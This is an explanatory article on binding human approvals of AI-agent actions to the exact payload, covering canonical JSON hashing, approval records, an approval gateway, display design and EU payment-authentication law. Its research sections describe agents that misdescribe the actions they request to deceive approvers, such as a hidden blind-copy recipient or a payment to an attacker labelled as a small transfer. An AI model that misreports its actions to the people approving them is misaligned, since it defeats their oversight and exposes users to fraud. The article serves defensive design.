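If the execution point has no stored copy of the reviewed payload, for example because a different company runs it, the approval system can send it a signed token containing the payload's digest. The execution point then hashes the payload it receives and compares the result with the digest in the token. A company that runs both systems should check the stored copy's digest and then execute that copy.

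### The JSON Canonicalization Scheme

Most tool calls use JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020) defines a canonical form for JSON called the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS). Many designs for agent approvals use JCS, although the RFC is an informational specification and not an official internet standard.

Suppose one program writes the invoice payment like this on Monday:

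```
{"operation": "pay_invoice", "payee": "M\u00fcller GmbH",
 "account": "DE89370400440532013000",
 "amount_cents": 124000, "currency": "EUR"}
```

On Wednesday another program writes it like this:

```
{"currency":"EUR","amount_cents":1.24e5,"payee":"Müller GmbH",
 "account":"DE89370400440532013000","operation":"pay_invoice"}
```

These are different bytes, so their digests differ. JCS converts both to the same text, which is a single line with no break (the break here is only for display):

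```
{"account":"DE89370400440532013000","amount_cents":124000,
"currency":"EUR","operation":"pay_invoice","payee":"Müller GmbH"}
```

It does this with a few rules:

- Fields appear in a fixed order, roughly alphabetical, including fields inside other fields. Lists keep their order, since swapping two items in a list can change its meaning.
- Spaces and line breaks between elements disappear.
- Numbers follow JavaScript's rules, so `1.24e5` becomes `124000` and `4.50` becomes `4.5`.
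- Characters in strings appear as themselves, except for quotation marks, backslashes and control characters. The code `\u00fc` therefore becomes `ü`.
- The result uses UTF-8, a standard way of storing text as bytes.

The open-source project AegisAgent decided not to hash the original bytes, although that would be simpler, because a program that passes a request along may reorder its fields, and the approval would then fail for no security reason. According to AegisAgent's *ADR-0003* (2026), its developers also decided not to use JCS unchanged, because libraries in different languages still disagreed on details such as unusual numbers. They wrote a stricter variant and test their Python, Go, TypeScript and Rust versions against the same examples. The variant has a version number in its name, so a later change to the rules won't invalidate old approvals.

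*Canonicalization Failures as a Recurring Vulnerability Class* (Brömme, 2026) explains that a program can produce the same output every time and still lack a canonical form. A program that always writes one half as "1/2" is consistent, but if the system also accepts "2/4", the number has two valid representations. Brömme identifies two basic failures: several byte sequences can represent one thing, or one byte sequence can represent several things. With approvals, the first failure usually causes the service to refuse a payment the manager approved, while the second can lead it to make a payment nobody approved.

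### Equal payments with different digests

JCS doesn't know what the text in a field means, so it treats some equivalent values as different. The system has to deal with these before it applies JCS:

| Two ways of writing the same thing | What the system should do first |
|---|---|
| `ü` as one character, or as `u` followed by a separate mark for the dots | Convert all text to one Unicode form |
| `"1240.00"` and `"1240.0"` | Fix the number of decimals |
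| `"2026-12-09T09:00:00+01:00"` and `"2026-12-09T08:00:00Z"` | Convert times to UTC in one format |
| No currency, or `"EUR"` written out | Fill in the default |

A program can change a payload's digest by reading a timestamp and writing it back, even if the time stays the same. Rundgren and colleagues give the example of `07:45:10Z`, which a program reads as a date and writes back as `07:45:10.000Z`. They tell developers to keep such values as strings until the canonical form is ready.

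Storing amounts as floating-point numbers can make digests differ, because binary floating point can't represent most decimal fractions exactly. A program that adds EUR 0.10 and EUR 0.20 this way gets 0.30000000000000004, and JCS keeps every digit. If another program reads the total from the invoice as 0.30, the two programs compute different digests. Storing the amount as an integer number of cents avoids the problem, as does using a string such as `"1240.00"` if every program uses the same number of decimals. Integers need a rule for each currency, because some currencies, such as the yen, have no cents.

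Gao and Clark (2026), in *Same Data, Different Bytes*, measured the effect of such harmless differences. They asked six language models to check datasets against the owner's record before using them to answer a question. With a checksum that ignored spaces and field order, the models accepted a harmlessly rewritten dataset and answered correctly in 28.5% of trials. With a digest that also ignored different ways of writing the same numbers and characters, they did so in 98.8%. They correctly rejected altered data in 97.4% of trials with the digest, compared with 93.8% with the checksum.

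The researchers chose the rewrites, so the experiment doesn't show how often real software produces them. A program that enforces an exact comparison would refuse every mismatch, whereas the models sometimes used their own judgment.

Converting text to one Unicode form doesn't merge letters that only look alike. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" are different characters, so swapping one for the other in a supplier's name changes the digest, as it should. Comparing digests doesn't help if the manager approved the look-alike name in the first place.

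### Different payments with the same digest

JCS stores numbers with limited precision, so some different whole numbers above 9,007,199,254,740,992 get the same canonical form. If a system stores invoice numbers as JSON numbers, invoice 9,007,199,254,740,993 gets the same canonical form as invoice 9,007,199,254,740,992. Invoice and account numbers should therefore be strings. As a further safeguard, Gao and Clark's program reads the canonical form back, compares every number with the original, and rejects the data if any digit has changed.

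Programs also differ in how they handle duplicate fields. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (2026) points out that if a payload contains two fields named "amount", some programs keep the last value, some keep the first and others reject the payload. The digest could then cover one amount while the payment service uses the other. JCS forbids duplicates, but many JSON readers drop one without warning before the canonicalization code receives the data, so the program has to check for duplicates while it reads the original text.

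Leaving out a default is dangerous when the default can change. Suppose the record contains no currency and the payment service defaults to euros at approval. If someone changes the default to pounds before execution, the digest still matches and the supplier receives GBP 1,240.00 instead of EUR 1,240.00. A time with no time zone has the same flaw, because 09:00 in Berlin and 09:00 in London are different moments.

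Some systems join the fields before hashing them, which can give different payments the same hash. For example, request 118 for 1240.00 and request 1181 for 240.00 both become `1181240.00`. Named JSON fields keep the values separate.

A system may also hash the same data for different purposes, such as logging a request and approving it. *AEX* (2026), a design for signed records of language-model requests and responses, puts a label such as "request" or "response" in front of the canonical data before hashing it, so a digest made for one purpose can't be used for another.

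### What the record has to contain

The amount and account number aren't enough to tie an approval to one payment. A complete record also has to establish who asked, who agreed and for how long:

| Field | In the invoice example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Pay an invoice | Approval to prepare a payment could also send it |
| Arguments | EUR 1,240.00 and the invoice number | The amount could change |
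| Target | The supplier's account | The money could go elsewhere |
| Requester | The invoice agent | Another agent could use the approval |
| Approver | The finance manager | The service couldn't check whether the right person approved |
| Session | The agent's run on Monday | A later run could use the approval |
| Nonce | A random value that the service accepts only once | One approval could pay the invoice twice |
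| Expiry | Wednesday at 18:00 | The approval could remain usable for months |

The system doesn't need to put all of these in one record. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft specification that may still change, uses two. The action record contains the operation, arguments, target and requester. The approval record contains the digest of the action record, the approver, the nonce, the expiry time and the service that should act on the approval. The approver signs the digest of the approval record. On Wednesday the payment service can rebuild the action record and take the nonce and expiry time from the signed approval. If it generated a new nonce instead, the digests wouldn't match.

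Schrock's draft requires a service to refuse an approval with missing, duplicate or unknown top-level fields. Unknown fields are a risk because the code that makes the payment could act on a field that the checking code ignores. The draft also writes amounts as strings and rejects every number that isn't a whole number within JCS's safe range, so floating-point amounts can't enter the record.

Sometimes a service can't complete a check, for instance because it can't reach the list of approvers. Schrock gives this a separate result, "indeterminate". The payment should stop just as it would after a mismatch, but staff can use the separate result to decide whether to look for a changed payment or a broken connection.

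A record can protect a sensitive detail, such as an account number, by storing a hash of the number combined with a random value called a salt. If the hash were unsalted, someone could hash likely account numbers until one matched. The payment service needs both the account number and the salt to recompute the hash.

### Microsoft's ADR 0030

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) presents open-source software for controlling agents while they run. Its developers explain their main design choices in short architecture decision records (ADRs), which cover the context, the decision and its consequences (Microsoft, *Architecture Decision Records*). ADR 0030, accepted in June 2026, deals with approvals.

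The toolkit hashes the complete action and compares the digest again before execution. When Kodathala and colleagues changed an action after approval, the toolkit refused it with a mismatch error. Adding hidden recipients also changed the digest, and a language model's recommendation couldn't replace a person's approval. They called the toolkit's design the strongest of those they tested from other developers.

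ADR 0030 calls for JCS, but the software writes floating-point numbers the way Python does. For example, Python writes the floating-point number 1240 as `1240.0`, while JCS requires `1240`. For three of five sample numbers, a checking program in another language would calculate a different digest and refuse an unchanged action. The project documents this limitation, which can't cause a wrong payment and doesn't affect companies that store amounts as integers or strings.

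ADR 0030 does not have the approver sign the digest, so anyone who later wants proof of what the manager approved has to trust the toolkit's records.

### The ASU gateway

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway, ASU (Agent Step-Up), that adds such a signature. ASU accepts only arguments listed in the tool's definition, allows at most one amount and one currency per call, and converts file paths and email addresses to a standard form. It then calculates the digest and sends the approval page to the manager's phone, bypassing the agent.

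The phone holds a passkey, a secret key that it uses after checking a fingerprint or PIN. It signs a value called a challenge, which the gateway calculates as follows:

```
challenge = SHA-256(JCS({tag, digest, approval_id, nonce, grant_digest}))
```

The tag indicates the purpose, and the digest identifies the payment. The approval ID and nonce tie the signature to this request. The last field is empty unless the manager also allows similar payments in future. Because the challenge depends on the payment's digest, the signature can't authorize a different payment. When the agent returns with the approval ID, the gateway marks the approval as used and executes its stored copy of the payment. These steps add little delay. On a laptop, handling a request that needed approval took a median of 3.5 milliseconds, and verifying the signature took 3.4.

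The researchers checked the design with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a security protocol for attacks or proves that none exist in it. In their model, the agent is hostile, chooses every tool call and sees everything the gateway returns. Tamarin proved that an action runs under an approval only if the person approved that same action beforehand. It also proved that each approval allows at most one execution, for any number of sessions.

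The proof that the person approved the action assumes that the person decides from the gateway's description instead of the agent's explanation, that only the phone's owner can register the first passkey, and that the approval page shows the payment the phone will sign. When the researchers removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. In one attack, the agent describes a payment of 500 to an attacker as "send 5 to alice". The person believes the description and approves, and the phone produces a valid signature for the payment to the attacker.

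Tamarin returned the expected result for all 53 statements the researchers gave it, including those they expected to be false. The proofs cover the design, but the gateway's approximately 5,600 lines of Python could still contain mistakes.

The team also ran scripted attacks on the software with simulated approvers. Changing the arguments or redirecting a symbolic link to another file after approval succeeded every time without binding and never with it. One-time codes stopped neither attack, because a code contains no information about the action it releases. One design that stopped both used a confirmation on the agent's own computer, so a phone wasn't required.

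Blocking the redirected link depended on finding the actual file before approval. ASU can find that file only when the program that carries out the action runs on the same computer as the gateway. On another computer, the same path could lead to a different file, and the gateway could not detect this.

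## Showing the approver the payload that will run

A matching digest doesn't show that the manager saw the payment the system hashed. Suppose the agent's payload sends EUR 1,240.00 to a stranger's account while the manager's phone displays the supplier's name. She approves, and on Wednesday the digests match because the payload never changed, even though nobody compared it with what her phone displayed.

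### The Bybit theft

In February 2025 thieves used a false display to steal more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required at least three people to approve each transaction, which they did through a web interface made by another company, Safe. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that the attackers altered what the approvers saw, so they unknowingly signed a transaction that gave the money away.

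Bybit's approvers thought they were moving funds between two of the company's own wallets. Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe's transaction security* reports that Bybit's chief executive said all of them saw the correct address on their screens. The security firm Sygnia found that the attackers had apparently taken over a Safe developer's computer and planted code aimed at these approvers, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*.

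Requiring several approvals didn't help, because every approver relied on the same interface. If separate software had generated a second display directly from the transaction, anyone who read it carefully could have noticed the mismatch.

An agent's approval step can fail in the same way without a break-in, if the agent writes the text that the approver reads.

### Building the display from the hashed record

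The usual remedy, called "what you see is what you sign", requires the screen to show exactly what the signature covers. For an agent's request, trusted code that the agent can't access should hash the record and build the display from that same record. If the agent adds an explanation, the display should label it as the agent's. A related rule in European payment law requires banks to show the payer the amount and the payee.

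A passkey alone doesn't solve the problem, because the phone can't display the challenge it signs. The manager sees whatever the approval page shows, so ASU's security proof had to assume an honest page.

Most agent software leaves the display to the developer. Among the runtimes that Kodathala and colleagues audited, only OpenClaw included an approval card that shows invisible characters and limits the length of the text. They also tested an MCP feature that lets a tool server send the user a question in a form. MCP's Python toolkit passed on the server's text unchanged. Payments of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through once the user accepted. Under the MCP specification, developers are already supposed to use a separate web page for sensitive requests.

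A display can also mislead by showing the wrong field. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents, the signed approval covers the payee's identifier, but the sample approval card shows a name the merchant chooses. Two payees with the same name would look the same to the buyer.

### ASU's display rules

ASU builds its approval card from the canonical record and follows these rules:

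| What the card does | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Shows the type of each value and puts text in quotation marks | The text "true" and the setting true would look the same |
| Names every recipient, account, web address and file path in the title | A second recipient could sit in a field that few people read |
| Marks invisible characters and replaces a run of blank ones with a count | Blank characters could push part of a command off the screen |
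| Shortens long values, adds a warning and offers a button to see the rest | The important part could be buried in a long text |
| Lists the agent's argument names separately, each starting with "arg." | An argument named "Verified by client" could pass for a statement by the system |
| Flags any command that contains a program written out in full | The approver could take it for an ordinary command |
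| Keeps the agent's explanation closed at first and labels it untrusted | The approver could mistake the agent's claims for checked facts |

Together, these rules should keep different payloads from looking alike. The researchers check this with an automated test that compares the cards of payloads with different digests. The card also shows the digest, but hardly anyone would notice a difference between two 64-character strings, so the readable fields have to differ too.

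ASU also never rebuilds a card that is already on the screen, so the amount can't change just as the manager is about to tap "Approve".

Kodathala and colleagues illustrate the rules with a user who asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss. The agent drafts the email with a blind copy to an outside address but mentions only the boss in its description. ASU's card shows both addresses in the title, along with a warning that there are two recipients, and puts the agent's description in the box for untrusted text.

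The researchers showed both versions to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the email when they saw only the agent's description and refused it when they saw the card. One model's stated reason for approving was "The action matches the user's request exactly."

### Simulated approvers and false descriptions

For a larger test, Kodathala and colleagues used AgentDojo, a set of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks for testing whether attackers can misdirect agents. They made 609 pairs, each combining a user's task with an action an attacker wanted. In every pair, the agent requested the attacker's action but described it as the step the user expected. Simple programs acted as the approver.

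| Simulated approver | Card written by the agent | ASU's card | ASU's card without the agent's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares what it sees with the task | 54% of attacks succeeded | 3% | 3% |
| Believes the agent's text whenever it appears | 54% | 54% | 5% |

The remaining 3% were actions that ASU's policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. The setup nearly guaranteed the improvement from 54% to 3%, because the first approver compared the card perfectly with the one the task should have produced. The researchers call this result an upper bound. The second row is more useful for design because it shows that an accurate card does not help an approver who reads only the agent's explanation next to it.

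A shorter card with only the payee and amount worked almost as well as the full card for the banking tasks, where the careful approver let through 1% of attacks. It worked less well for actions such as emails, where the harm may be in the text or an extra recipient. With honest descriptions and an approver that sometimes overlooked details, attacks succeeded 20% of the time with the short card and 6% with the full one.

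A separate phone again had no measurable advantage over a trusted display on the agent's computer. But no experiment tampered with that computer's display, so the result is weak evidence about a case like Bybit. A phone that loads its page from the same compromised source would show the same false transaction. Phones can also be infected. *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs* (Alhanahnah and Chadwick, 2016) describes the Eurograbber thefts of 2012, in which criminals infected both the computers and phones of bank customers and stole more than EUR 36 million.

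### Language models as approvers

Some products already use a language model as the approver, so Kodathala and colleagues tested the 15 models on more than the email. Each model judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked somewhat suspicious. It saw each request in three forms: the agent's description alone, ASU's card, and the card without the agent's explanation. The models came from nine companies and made 6,120 decisions in total.

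With only the description, the models refused 30% of the harmful requests, and with the card they refused 98%. Even the weakest model refused 90% with the card, more than the 52% the best model refused with only the description.

Without the card, models never caught a hidden recipient, a false account of the action or a command padded with blanks, because the agent's description left out the harmful part. They did catch 96% of web addresses containing a look-alike letter, because the description repeated the address. With the card, the hardest requests to catch were those with a plausible substitute, such as an account number with two digits swapped, and models refused 88% of these.

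Unlike the gullible simulated approver, the models weren't misled by the agent's explanation once they had the card. Removing the explanation changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model.

The card also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, whereas they refused none when shown the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholders instead of real message texts. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the models objected to the placeholder. Without those, the rate would have been about 2%. A real card could still cause similar refusals if it showed internal codes that the approver had never seen.

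### How well people check payment details

None of these experiments involved people, so research on online banking gives a better idea of what a finance manager would notice. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) studied banks that text customers the payment details and a confirmation code. The customer is supposed to check the details before copying the code into the bank's website.

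Three of the researchers later summarized the results in *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010). When half the digits of the account number had changed, 21% of participants failed to notice. When only one digit in eight had changed, 61% of the altered payments went through. The messages were accurate, but they didn't protect people who failed to read them closely.

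The manager's job is harder. The German account number in the earlier invoice example has 22 characters, and because she didn't type it herself, she has to find the invoice before she can check the number.

Alhanahnah and Chadwick tested whether reading payment details aloud would help people notice changes. Ten students used a simulated device that displayed each payment, then one that also spoke the account number and amount. Seven missed a single changed digit with the silent device, and four did with the speaking one. Everyone used the silent device first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

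Alhanahnah and Chadwick then ran a larger trial online, changing anywhere from one digit to the whole account number. Participants spotted the change 12% of the time with the silent device and 33% with the speaking one. Only 413 of the 2,249 submissions were usable, and the researchers suspect that many of the remaining participants approved everything without looking so they could get paid sooner. The trial is therefore a poor measure of what attentive people can see, but it may be a fair imitation of an employee with many approvals to get through.

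### When exact arguments are not enough

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 80 volunteers to one of four displays. Each volunteer judged 12 agent requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
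| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Showing approvers the exact arguments helped, but they still approved more than two in five harmful requests. In one of the study's examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file named `report.csv`. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, but the agent has put the individual invoice rows in the file. The arguments don't include the file's contents, so the approver needs to know what went into it to catch this.

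The advantage of the fourth display over the third is uncertain. After adjustment it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The share of harmful requests was also unrealistically high, and people have much less reason to stay alert in an office where almost every request is fine.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 34 people to approve or refuse each of 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day. Plain descriptions of the actions stated the recipient, data or amount involved. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants approved these 40.3% of the time.

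Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would probably welcome. But 12 also let it read private messages, and the approval rate excluding the airport call was still about a third. So even when the description is accurate, much still depends on the approver's judgment, and people may approve an action just because it sounds useful.

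### Labels and automatic comparisons

ASU's label on untrusted text works only if people understand who wrote what. *Who am I Talking to?* (2026) surveyed 4,400 people and then another 3,057 about whether parts of a screen came from the operating system, an app, a browser or a website. Participants named the right source 55% of the time on desktops and 53% on phones. Adding a "Security & Privacy" brand to Android permission requests made no difference.

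The survey didn't test a box labeled "untrusted", which may work better. For payments, though, it seems safer to leave the agent's explanation off the card. The manager needs the payee, account, amount and invoice, and the system can supply all of these from its own records.

Software should also take over the comparisons that people do badly. Alzomai and colleagues proposed that a customer photograph the payment on the computer screen with a phone, which would read the picture and compare it with the bank's message. In their test, 49 of 60 attempts produced usable text. A company with an agent can do without the camera and compare the account number with earlier payments to the same supplier. ASU makes a similar check and warns the approver about a first-time recipient. A warning such as "First payment to this account" is much easier to notice than one wrong digit in 22.

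Another solution is to have the approver enter the details again. Alhanahnah and Chadwick preferred a card reader used by German banks to their own speaking device because the customer types some of the payment details into the reader, which calculates a code from them. If the bank has received different details, the code doesn't match and the bank refuses the payment. A typing error also stops the payment, which is annoying but safe. The manager would need to copy the details from the invoice, because copying them from the agent's request would only confirm what the agent had written.

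## Payment codes tied to amount and payee under European law

The German card reader calculates a code that works for only one set of payment details. EU law requires the same of most online payments and calls it dynamic linking. Under the EU's 2015 payment services directive (PSD2), banks and other payment providers must apply strong customer authentication when a customer starts an electronic payment. They have to check the customer in at least two ways, for example with a phone and a fingerprint. For online payments, they must also link the authentication to a specific amount and a specific payee.

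Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) sets out the details. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, publishes answers to questions about how banks should apply it.

### What Article 5 requires

The article belongs to the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* and sets four requirements:

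1. The payer is aware of the amount and the payee.
2. The authentication code is specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
3. The code that the bank accepts corresponds to that original amount and payee.
4. Any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

The bank must also protect the amount and payee from tampering throughout authentication. It must do the same for the information the payer sees on the screen, from the creation of the code to its use. A false display like the one in the Bybit theft would therefore put a bank in breach of the rule, even if the code matched the payment exactly.

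### Computing a code

The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology. Its fourth recital, which EU Monitor reproduces, mentions one-time passwords, digital signatures and other cryptographic methods. One simple method is an HMAC, a digest that depends on a secret key as well as the data. Here the bank and the manager's phone share the key:

```
message = JCS({"account": "DE89370400440532013000",
               "amount_cents": 124000, "currency": "EUR",
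               "nonce": "7f3a91c2"})
code    = HMAC-SHA-256(secret key, message)
```

For the invoice, it would work like this:

1. The bank receives the payment order and picks a fresh nonce.
2. It sends the payee, account number, amount and nonce to its app on the manager's phone.
3. The app displays the payment, and the manager confirms it with a fingerprint.
4. The app computes the code from the values it received and sends it back.
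5. The bank computes the code again from the order it is about to execute and compares the two.

Because of the nonce, two payments of EUR 1,240.00 to the same account get different codes, so last month's code can't release this month's payment. If customers have to type the code, the bank may shorten it to eight digits. A random guess then has a one in 100 million chance of matching, so the bank should also limit attempts.

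Like the one-time codes that Kodathala and colleagues tested, a random number that the bank sends by text message doesn't depend on the payment. It can still meet the requirements if the bank stores the amount and payee with the number and checks that they match the order before paying.

The bank also needs to know the amount and payee before it can compute the code. One question to the EBA described mobile transfers in which the customer authenticates before these are known. Another concerned EMV, the chip card standard, which at the time could sign only the amount, so the resulting code wouldn't reveal a changed payee.

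### The invoice after authentication

Suppose the manager confirms the EUR 1,240.00 payment in the bank's app on Monday and schedules it for Wednesday. Here is what Article 5 means for changes in between:

| What changes | Is the code still valid? |
|---|---|
| The amount rises to EUR 1,420.00 | No |
| The supplier's account number is replaced | No |
| A credit note reduces the amount to EUR 940.00 | No |
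| The invoice number in the payment reference changes | Yes |
| The supplier postpones the delivery | Yes |
| The payment moves to the following week | Yes |

The EBA has stated that when the exact amount is known in advance, the final amount must match the one the payer agreed to. The manager would therefore have to authenticate the new payment as well, even though the credit note only lowers the amount.

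This protection starts when the approver authenticates with the bank. If she approves an invoice in the company's own software on Monday and the agent sends the order to the bank on Wednesday, the bank has no record of Monday's decision. If the agent's order is for EUR 1,420.00 and she approved a different amount, the code will be for EUR 1,420.00 unless whoever authenticates notices the difference. The regulation also lets banks skip strong authentication for some business-only payment channels if the authorities are satisfied that these are equally secure. The company therefore needs its own check that Wednesday's order matches Monday's approval.

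### When the final amount is unknown

Someone who orders groceries online can't know the exact total, because the shop still has to weigh the vegetables and may replace some items. For card payments like this, Article 5 ties the code to the amount the payer agreed to have blocked on the account. If the customer agrees to EUR 110 and the groceries cost EUR 104, the bank can pay with the existing code. If they cost EUR 116, the bank has to authenticate the customer again or decline the payment. According to the EBA, the same limit applies when the final amount is unknown and the bank doesn't block any money.

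The European Banking Federation had argued for more flexibility. It read "any change" as covering only changes during authentication, so the rule would not have applied to later increases. It pointed out that a shop may pick the groceries at 4 a.m., when the customer isn't there to confirm a new total. Blocking a larger sum in advance ties up the customer's money, and charging the difference separately costs the merchant more and confuses the customer. The federation also argued that a second authentication adds no security, because the customer has already approved a legitimate purchase and can claim a refund if the price is unreasonable.

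The practical complaints are fair, but the security argument assumes that the increase is honest. The bank can't tell from the customer's first code whether the cheese weighed more than expected or the merchant added EUR 50 for nothing. If the customer notices an overcharge, a refund may correct it later. The UK's financial regulator was more lenient and proposed allowing increases of up to 20%, according to The Payments Association's *Let’s talk about Strong Customer Authentication*.

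### Batches of payments

Companies often pay many invoices at once, and Article 5 allows a single code for the whole batch. The code must be specific to the total amount and the payees. Malta's central bank asked whether the code had to cover every account number, since a file might contain thousands. The EBA answered that it did, and that changing, adding or deleting any account number must invalidate the code. The bank can do this fairly easily by hashing the whole list and computing the code from the digest.

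The EBA explained in another answer that the payer doesn't have to look at every payee but must be able to check the list. A manager who sees only "48 payments, EUR 61,300.00" and taps "Approve" has still approved all 48 payments.

For batch payments, Article 5 requires the code to cover the total and the payees, but neither of the EBA's answers on batches requires it to cover each payee's share. If a batch pays EUR 1,240.00 to one supplier and EUR 310.00 to another, and software swaps the two amounts, the total is still EUR 1,550.00 and the account numbers are the same. A code that covers only the total and the payees would not detect the swap. A bank can prevent this by including the individual amounts in the list it hashes, and there is little reason not to.

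### Fraud that a valid code doesn't stop

The code contains nothing about the goods, the delivery date or the purpose of the payment. It also can't show whether somebody deceived the payer. If a fraudster emails the company a convincing invoice with their own account number and the manager approves it, the code is valid for a payment to that account.

The EBA (2025) and the European Central Bank put payment fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) at EUR 4.2 billion in 2024, or about 0.002% of the value of all transactions, up from EUR 3.5 billion in 2023. Credit transfers, the type of payment in the invoice example, accounted for EUR 2.5 billion of the 2024 total and cards for EUR 1.3 billion, according to Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit 2.5bn* (2025).

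In most card fraud, the criminal issues the payment order, typically with stolen card details or credentials (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk*, 2025). With credit transfers, criminals more often manipulate the payer into sending the money. Such manipulation accounted for more than half of credit-transfer fraud by value, which means over EUR 1.25 billion, and its share had risen sharply since 2023.

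Newer figures from Cyprus's central bank look similar. In the first half of 2025, manipulation accounted for 59% of fraudulent credit transfers and unauthorized payments for the other 41%, while 97% of card fraud was unauthorized (Cyprus Mail, *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams*, 2026).

The EBA and the European Central Bank conclude that strong authentication still works against the fraud it was designed to prevent, especially with cards. That is plausible, but the totals don't show how much dynamic linking contributes. A second factor would stop many thieves who have a stolen password even if the code weren't linked to the payment. The growing share of manipulation could mean that the codes have pushed criminals from altering payments to persuading people, or that persuasion has become easier for other reasons. Fraud statistics also don't count an agent's mistaken payment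 of EUR 1,420.00.

PwC Legal expects AI to make impersonation more effective and advises payment firms to add prompts that ask customers to pause and verify. Calling the supplier on a number she already has would be more useful to the manager.

### The Payment Services Regulation

The EU is replacing PSD2 with a new directive and a Payment Services Regulation. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a deal in November 2025. Parliament's economic committee approved the regulation by 50 votes to 2 in May 2026 (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The Council adopted its position on October 29 by 27 votes to 0. As of November 2, Parliament's second reading, the signature and publication were still to come (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026).

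The compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps dynamic linking for online payments. It also extends the requirement to payments made by holding a phone to a terminal if the authentication needs the phone's internet connection, although providers may use other measures with the same effect. Most of the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so probably not before autumn 2028. The EBA has to draft new technical standards within a year of entry into force, so the detailed wording of Article 5 may change.

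Several other provisions affect the invoice payment:

- **Altered payments.** A payment doesn't count as authorized if a third party started or modified it without the customer's consent. Normally the bank then has to refund it by the end of the next business day.
- **Spending limits.** Customers can set a maximum per payment or per period, and the bank must refuse anything above it. A limit of EUR 1,300 would stop the EUR 1,420.00 payment even if somebody authenticated it. Raising a limit remotely takes four hours to take effect, unless the customer has changed the delay.
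- **Suspected fraud.** The bank must suspend a payment if it has objective reasons to suspect fraud, even after a valid authentication. An unusual payment isn't enough by itself.
- **Withdrawal.** The manager can cancel a payment scheduled for Wednesday until the end of Tuesday.

Banks already compare the payee's name with the account number for euro transfers, and the regulation also extends this check to all credit transfers, so the manager doesn't have to recognize the number herself. Businesses that submit payments in packages can opt out, or agree that the bank runs the check after they authorize the payments. If the check runs afterward, they can let the bank pay without asking again when the name matches, when it almost matches, or when the check isn't available for technical reasons. A cautious company would allow this only when the name matches, because the last option lets a payment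 go out unchecked.

Consumers get a refund if a fraudster tricks them by impersonating their bank through its communication channels, unless they were grossly negligent. The finance manager's company wouldn't get a refund for a fraudulent invoice under this rule, because it isn't a consumer and the fraudster would be impersonating a supplier rather than its bank.

### Recurring payments and payments the payee starts

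PSD2 requires strong authentication when the payer initiates a payment. If a software supplier charges the company's card every month under an earlier agreement, the supplier initiates the payments, so nobody generates a new code. The new regulation makes this explicit for payments that the payee initiates without the payer's involvement, but it requires strong authentication when the payer gives the mandate for them online and the payment provider takes part.

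That mandate is a standing grant, an approval that covers several future actions within stated limits. The limits can be loose. If the authorization didn't specify the exact amount, the payer has eight weeks to claim a refund of a payment that was higher than they could reasonably have expected. This works well enough for a subscription that doubles in price, but the payer has to compare the amounts themselves, and the comparison happens after the payment instead of before it.

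Under the current regulation, a payer who starts recurring transfers authenticates when setting up or changing a series with the same amount and payee, and the bank can skip authentication for later payments. The Council of the EU text adds an exemption for recurring transfers that the payer's bank makes at the payee's request. The payer and payee must have agreed on the frequency and amounts, or on the circumstances in which the amounts can vary, and the payer must have authenticated when setting up the arrangement. This exemption applies as soon as the new regulation enters into force, unlike most of the regulation's provisions.

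### Payments started by AI agents

The EU has no special rules for payments made through AI agents, which remain subject to PSD2 and its authentication standards, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The new regulation's articles on consent and authentication don't add any. Whether a payment needs strong authentication therefore depends largely on who initiates it. The EBA treats credit transfers as payer-initiated by definition, so a transfer that the company's agent prepares still needs strong authentication unless an exemption applies.

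Card purchases are harder to classify. BRC's *PSD3 agentic commerce and the new frontier of payment risk* points out that when an agent both chooses the product and makes the payment, the distinction between customer-initiated and merchant-initiated payments becomes unclear. If the merchant counts as the initiator, the payer may have authenticated only the original mandate. Treating every agent purchase as merchant-initiated just because no person was present would be risky, since the agent was acting for the payer.

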